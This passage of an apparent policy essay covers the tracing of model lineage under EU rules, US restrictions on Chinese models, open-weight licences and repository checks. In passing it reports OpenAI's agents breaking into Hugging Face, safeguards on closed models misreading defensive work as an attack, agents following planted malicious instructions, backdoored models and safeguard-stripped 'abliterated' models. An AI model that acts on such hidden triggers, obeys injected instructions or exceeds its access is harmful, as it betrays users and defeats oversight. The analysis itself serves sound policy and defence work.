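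Composer 2 is an exception. If Robinson's figures are right, Cursor used about three times as much computation as was used to train the base model, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then probably count as a provider if it offered Composer 2 in the EU. The Commission's template for the public summary has a field for the names of any models the provider modified, so Cursor would have had to disclose the Kimi base regardless of its agreement with Moonshot.

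However, planting a backdoor takes so little computation that the amount used is a poor guide to the danger of hidden behaviour. A modifier who stays below the compute threshold has no duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, whatever the modification does.

Developers who publish a model's weights and information about it under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply the technical documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the public summary. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers must also carry out adversarial tests, protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Under the guidelines, a licence does not count as open-source if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial agreement. Llama 4 and Kimi K3 would therefore probably not qualify, but a model under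 an MIT or Apache licence could.

The exemption is an awkward compromise for tracing. It spares small open projects paperwork, but the documentation it waives includes information meant for companies that build on the model. The public summary remains the most useful part of these rules for finding affected derivatives.

### US policy on models from China

The United States has no equivalent general duty on people who modify models. Federal policy has concentrated on where models come from. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Commerce Department to assess the security of foreign models, including possible backdoors. In September 2025, the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading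 US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Outsiders could exploit this weakness, but it does not show that DeepSeek had planted anything in the model.

In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress also ordered the Department of Defense to remove AI developed by DeepSeek from its systems, with some exceptions. Such a rule works only if the buyer knows what a product was made from. A buyer who checked only the seller's nationality could have accepted Composer 2 as an American model.

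Wider limits were under debate when Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Kimi's Tightrope*, by Graham Webster and Kevin Xu, explains how K3's licence could make restrictions easier. It cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban simply downloading weights, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. But a US cloud company that needs a contract with Moonshot is clearly doing business with it. The Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries if it considers them a national security threat, and placing Moonshot on a sanctions list would also make such contracts illegal. Webster and Xu consider the licence's $20 million threshold so low that almost every cloud platform reselling models would need an agreement.

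Supporters of limits can cite dependence on suppliers under a rival government and cases such as the Qwen upload attempt. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic and US officials have also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of US models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Supporters can also argue that open-weight models are hard to supervise and easy to strip of their safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. This problem is real, but it applies equally to open-weight models from Meta or OpenAI.

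More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that these models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that openness lets more people find and fix weaknesses, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for instance, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

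Banning models by country of origin looks like a weak defence against hidden behaviour, since domestic suppliers can tamper with models too. A ban would also give companies that already use Chinese models a reason to hide it. Cursor failed to name its base model even though using it was legal, so investigators could expect even less openness under a ban.

### Can rules bind someone who ignores them?

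A requirement to include a copyright notice is unlikely to deter someone who plants a backdoor. They could even comply fully with the licence by putting the right name, label and notice on a model that steals passwords. If the original developer is the attacker, the licence mostly binds the victims, because its duties fall on those who receive the model.

A missing licence text does little to help hosts choose which models to examine for malice, because honest uploaders usually omit it too. In the audit by Jewitt and colleagues, 95.8% of permissively labelled models lacked the text. Even if every malicious uploader left it out, its absence would raise the odds that a model was malicious by a factor of only about 1.04 (1/0.958).

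The rules have more force against others in the supply chain. If a model breaks its licence, a repository can remove it without proving that it contains a backdoor. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023, with staff citing a section of the underlying project's licence. The example shows that repositories can use licences to remove models, including for reasons unrelated to safety.

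Commercial users have reputations and assets to protect. Cursor acknowledged its base model soon after the discovery, without a lawsuit. Large customers can also use contracts to require what public licences leave out, such as the hash of the base model, signed records of each change and the results of a trial finetuning. Ogawa and colleagues give the example of a company that pays a contractor to finetune a model and needs to check that the contractor used the specified base. A provenance test can help if the company receives the weights.

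Repositories could do the most, since nearly everyone uses them. Hugging Face could require uploaders to name the base model and give its hash, or to declare that there was none. Complying honestly would take a minute, while a dishonest uploader would have to make a false statement that others could later test against the weights. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst mistake a lineage tool can make, so a host that finds a mismatch should ask for a correction before removing anything. A false statement would give the host a good reason to scan that model before others, though it would not show what the model had been trained to do.
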